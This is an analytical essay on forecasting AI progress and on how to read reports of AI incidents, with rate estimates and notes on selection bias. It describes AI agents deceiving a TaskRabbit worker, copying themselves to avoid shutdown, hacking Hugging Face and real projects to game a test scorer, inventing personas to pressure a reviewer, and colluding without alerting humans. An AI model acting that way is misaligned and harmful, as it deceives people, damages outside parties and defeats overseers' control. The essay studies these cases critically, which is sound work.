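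The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the forecasters averaged within each category first. If they had counted all 15 equally, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. The choice of comparison curve also matters, since measurements of AI's time horizon were at 104% of a typical curve from the team's timelines model but at 66% of a curve the team had published by mistake.

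Second Thoughts, a blog, pointed out that the score for how much AI speeds up AI research was only 17%. This measure matters more than revenue or valuation, since the story depends on AI helping to build better AI. One of the forecasters replied that the score was low mostly because the team had changed its mind about how much AI was helping at the start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team first thought AI made research 1.3 times as fast in early 2025 and predicted 1.6 times by the end of the year, but later decided that the true figures were 1.1 at the start and 1.35 at the end. The speed-up grew by 0.05 of the expected 0.3 (17%) if measured from the original estimate, but by 0.25 (83%) if measured from the corrected one. The reply is reasonable, but it also means that the story overstated how much AI was helping at the start.

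Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), an outside review, broadly agreed about the agents, which had made great progress in coding and research, while shopping agents and AI browsers for the public had done poorly. The forecasters became more favourable to the story as the year went on. In August they estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the story's pace.

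Other forecasters made mistakes too, often in the opposite direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated it most. AI experts had also been too slow, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The results vary by measure, though. In a survey about AI in 2025, the average forecast for the SWE-bench Verified score at the end of the year was 88%, but the actual score was 81%. The same forecasters predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concludes that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much because of the overestimates.

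The *AI 2027* team has moved its dates both later and earlier. In early 2026 they were later than at publication. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reported that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. If the team's central date can move by years within months, the date in the story deserves much less weight than the order of events.

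So far the comparison has tested only the least disputed part of the story. People who expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did could also have predicted unreliable agents and rising revenue in 2025, so these correct predictions hardly favour one view over the other. The ending in which AI kills everyone and the ending in which people keep control share the same 2025 and 2026, so nothing that happened in those years could make one ending more likely than the other.

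## How much do reports of real AI incidents show?

A reliable report of an AI incident shows that a system can behave in a certain way under certain conditions, but it rarely shows how often. People who retell the incident often leave out the conditions, and a true report can then mislead as badly as fiction such as *The Terminator*.

### The worker who asked about robots

In the autumn of 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told a story about GPT-4 on the American talk show *Morning Joe*. OpenAI had tested whether the model could solve CAPTCHAs, the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. It couldn't, so it went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve one. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker believed this and helped. One of the hosts called the example terrifying, according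 to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*

The story had been circulating since March 2023, when Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* told it in a few steps, starting with GPT-4 going to TaskRabbit. Harari's version closely followed the one in OpenAI's system card, a document about the model's training and failures. Quanta Magazine points out that the card also left out the instructions and human help GPT-4 received. The Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, later published the record in *The TaskRabbit example*.

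| | Popular version | Test record |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided to hire someone | GPT-4 | Researchers, who told GPT-4 to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service |
| Where the means came from | Not mentioned | Researchers supplied a TaskRabbit account, the fake name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 |
| Who operated the website | GPT-4 | A researcher, who carried out GPT-4's typed commands and described the screen to it |
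| Who thought of asking the worker to solve a CAPTCHA | GPT-4 | A researcher |
| Who made up the excuse | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| How it ended | The trick worked | The CAPTCHA expired and GPT-4 never logged in |

The worker opened the account, but GPT-4 met another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It wrote that it could delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself. A researcher deleted this and wrote instead that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and GPT-4 then sent the worker a screenshot. The worker solved that CAPTCHA and did not ask whether GPT-4 was a robot until the site required a second one. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

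The researchers helped because they wanted to explore abilities slightly beyond those of the models they had. This is a sensible way to look for early warnings, but it means the test can't show what GPT-4 would have managed alone.

Quanta Magazine argues that even the lie is unremarkable, because chatbots produce likely text and poor eyesight is a likely reason for someone called Mary Brown to need help with a CAPTCHA. That may well explain the excuse, but GPT-4 still gave the worker false information. Although the fake name encouraged it to pose as a person, nobody told it to deny being a robot. The record therefore supports the claim that a model can deceive someone to get on with a task without being told to deceive them, but not Harari's suggestion that GPT-4 came up with the whole plan.

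Articles that debunk incident reports also need checking. Quanta corrected its article on 14 April 2026 because it had wrongly described how people guided the model. The corrected version still says in one place that the researchers were OpenAI's and in another that the Alignment Research Center ran the experiment.

### A chatbot told to succeed at all costs

In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton described another test to an audience at the Royal Institution in London. In his account, a chatbot learned from researchers that another version, stored on a separate server, would take its place. The researchers then discovered that the chatbot had copied itself to that server. Hinton concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down".

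Quanta Magazine compared Hinton's account with transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI models. The researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy around the world "at all cost" and said that nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email saying that the company had abandoned this aim and would shut the chatbot down. The email also described how the chatbot might copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. The article doesn't say whether that paragraph describes the same test, so his account may not be based on the test in the transcripts.

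If they are, the test is poor evidence that chatbots "want to survive like we do", as Hinton put it. A chatbot with a will to survive might copy itself, but one only following its instructions might too, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The test gives more support to the narrower argument Hinton made when the magazine questioned him, that a system has to survive to achieve its goals. The same argument is behind HAL and Skynet.

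The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called this a very old argument and thought it wrong about how intelligence works. A person who goes to fetch someone a cup of coffee doesn't first gather all the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop them. Her example shows that having a goal needn't lead to such behaviour, but the person fetching coffee hasn't been told that nothing else matters. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo objected that survival can't be a mere subgoal. He argued that to care about surviving, a machine would need something like a living body, which falls apart unless it keeps maintaining itself. He may be right about caring, but if a chatbot copied itself to a new server, the copy would be there whether or not the chatbot cared about surviving.

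The fact that people prompted the behaviour is a good reply to the claim that a chatbot has a will of its own, but it doesn't make the chatbot safe to put in control of a company's servers. Mitchell herself warned that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it was only role-playing. As with other misuse of AI, the risk also depends on how often people give such an instruction, which the test doesn't measure. This may be rare, but if one user in 100,000 did so, a system with 100 million users would receive the instruction from 1,000 of them, some of whom would give it on purpose.

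Quanta Magazine went further, calling the alarming accounts "just stories or, more to the point, marketing copy". It said there was no reason to fear that AI would trick or destroy people to avoid being shut down, unless people told it to.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Three months later, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had told them to. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. The researchers published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

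OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a test program through one particular weakness and was told that any other approach would fail. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, though OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking for the test.

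The percentage of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted. The 700 that joined were about 58% of those that used the message board. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. But if OpenAI started 20,000 agents, only 3.5% took part, and if it started 50,000, only 1.4% did. Because the agents recruited and encouraged one another, the attack was closer to one incident than to 700, and none of these figures gives the chance that an agent working alone would attack a company.

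The apparent motive was to cheat on the test. The creators of the exercises estimate that they accidentally made 30% to 40% of them impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given these exercises looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. They soon worked out the answers, but believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. Hundreds of them attacked a company, largely to learn how to get past that check. According to METR, OpenAI was not using any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

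The investigators used AI to sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by motive. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents, with some agents counted more than once. The investigators had no time to check this sorting carefully. They also relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, and some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

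Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but very few held back. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

So one can no longer claim that such accounts are only stories. The target was a real company that published its own timeline of the intrusion, so this was not just an AI developer advertising how powerful its product was. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something and given many of them impossible tasks, so one could still say that it prompted the behaviour. Agents on the message board also received requests from other agents, which they may have taken as instructions. But the instructions here ruled out what the agents did, which makes this case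 very different from telling a chatbot to pursue a goal at all costs.

Quanta's doubts about a will to survive have held up better. Some agents agreed to experiments likely to ruin their scores or end their runs, because the results would help the others. This is only weak evidence against a survival instinct, since many of them believed they had already lost their chance of passing. But the attack doesn't show that the agents wanted to survive, and they didn't need that desire to do harm.

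### From an anecdote to a rate

The Hugging Face investigation can't provide a rate, but a report published the same month by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closer. AISI had been testing seven models on simulated computer networks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

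In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into approving it, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

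Because AISI reported the number of runs, one can estimate a rate, which is 10/122, or about 8%. There were 19 separate actions, but dividing 19 by 122 would count some runs several times. Ten cases are also few enough for luck to matter. One common way to allow for luck is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 10/122 and n = 122, the interval runs from about 4.5% to 14%. If AISI repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

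The overall figure does not show the large differences between models. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only one used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The five others together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

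The overall rate of 8% depends partly on how often AISI used each model. If AISI had used Mythos 5 in every run, the rate would probably have been more than twice as high.

The intervals are also too narrow, because the formula assumes that the runs were independent. AISI found that one agent had left accounts and instructions online that later agents discovered and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained line of activity. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 40 independent ones (an invented figure), the interval for the overall rate would be about 3% to 21%.

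Above all, the 8% comes from runs in which AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, to find out the most that the models could do. The challenges were hard, and faulty instructions made success within the rules look impossible to some agents. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. None of these conditions arise when someone asks a chatbot to plan a holiday, so the 8% is not an estimate of how often ordinary sessions end in an attack on a stranger.

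The faulty instructions don't explain every case, since in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. It is also unclear to what extent the agents believed their targets were part of a fictional exercise. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Estimating a rate for ordinary use would require examining a random sample of ordinary sessions. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, but how much that reassures us should depend on how thoroughly people have looked. AISI staff noticed the problem three days after it began, when a general security system flagged unusual traffic. They are now checking earlier tests for cases they may have missed.

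### What a report has to state

A report should begin with the instructions the models were given, any help or tools they had, and any safeguards that were missing, because incidents that sound alike can be very different. Axios reported that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website during a test by Irregular, a safety-testing company. Someone had given the models internet access by mistake, and the website had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. "AI hacks real company" describes both this incident and the attack on Hugging Face, but in Irregular's test the models may have thought they were attacking the fictional company.

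Even accurate accounts of one incident can leave different impressions. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls the conduct in the AISI runs "genie behavior", which draws attention to the agents. Willison wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies", which draws attention to the people who connected the agents to the internet. Neither description should suggest an escape, because the agents never broke out of their test environment, as Scientific American also reported.

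The number of attempts matters as well. If a model lies in 1% of runs, a tester who runs it 300 times has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one lie, and can publish that transcript. The transcript would look the same if the model lied every time. The Alignment Research Center published one run of its GPT-4 test without saying how many others there were, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4 usually lied.

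Readers also need to know how the cases were selected. OpenAI first gave the Hugging Face investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A participation rate calculated from these would have been close to 100%, whatever the other agents had done. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, which made it possible to calculate the 90% figure. But these still leave out agents that never found the board. One remedy is to record incidents as they occur instead of collecting the memorable ones afterwards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal for AI companies to log all such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth.

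Finally, a report should say who checked it and on what terms. AISI investigated its own tests and said it intended to arrange an outside review by METR. At OpenAI, the outside investigators spent six days on site and took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that, when editing the report, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

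A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. Under OpenAI's terms, readers have to take the investigators' word that nothing important is missing, though that doesn't make the findings false. Readers can, by contrast, see most of the exchange in the GPT-4 test for themselves, including the line a researcher wrote.
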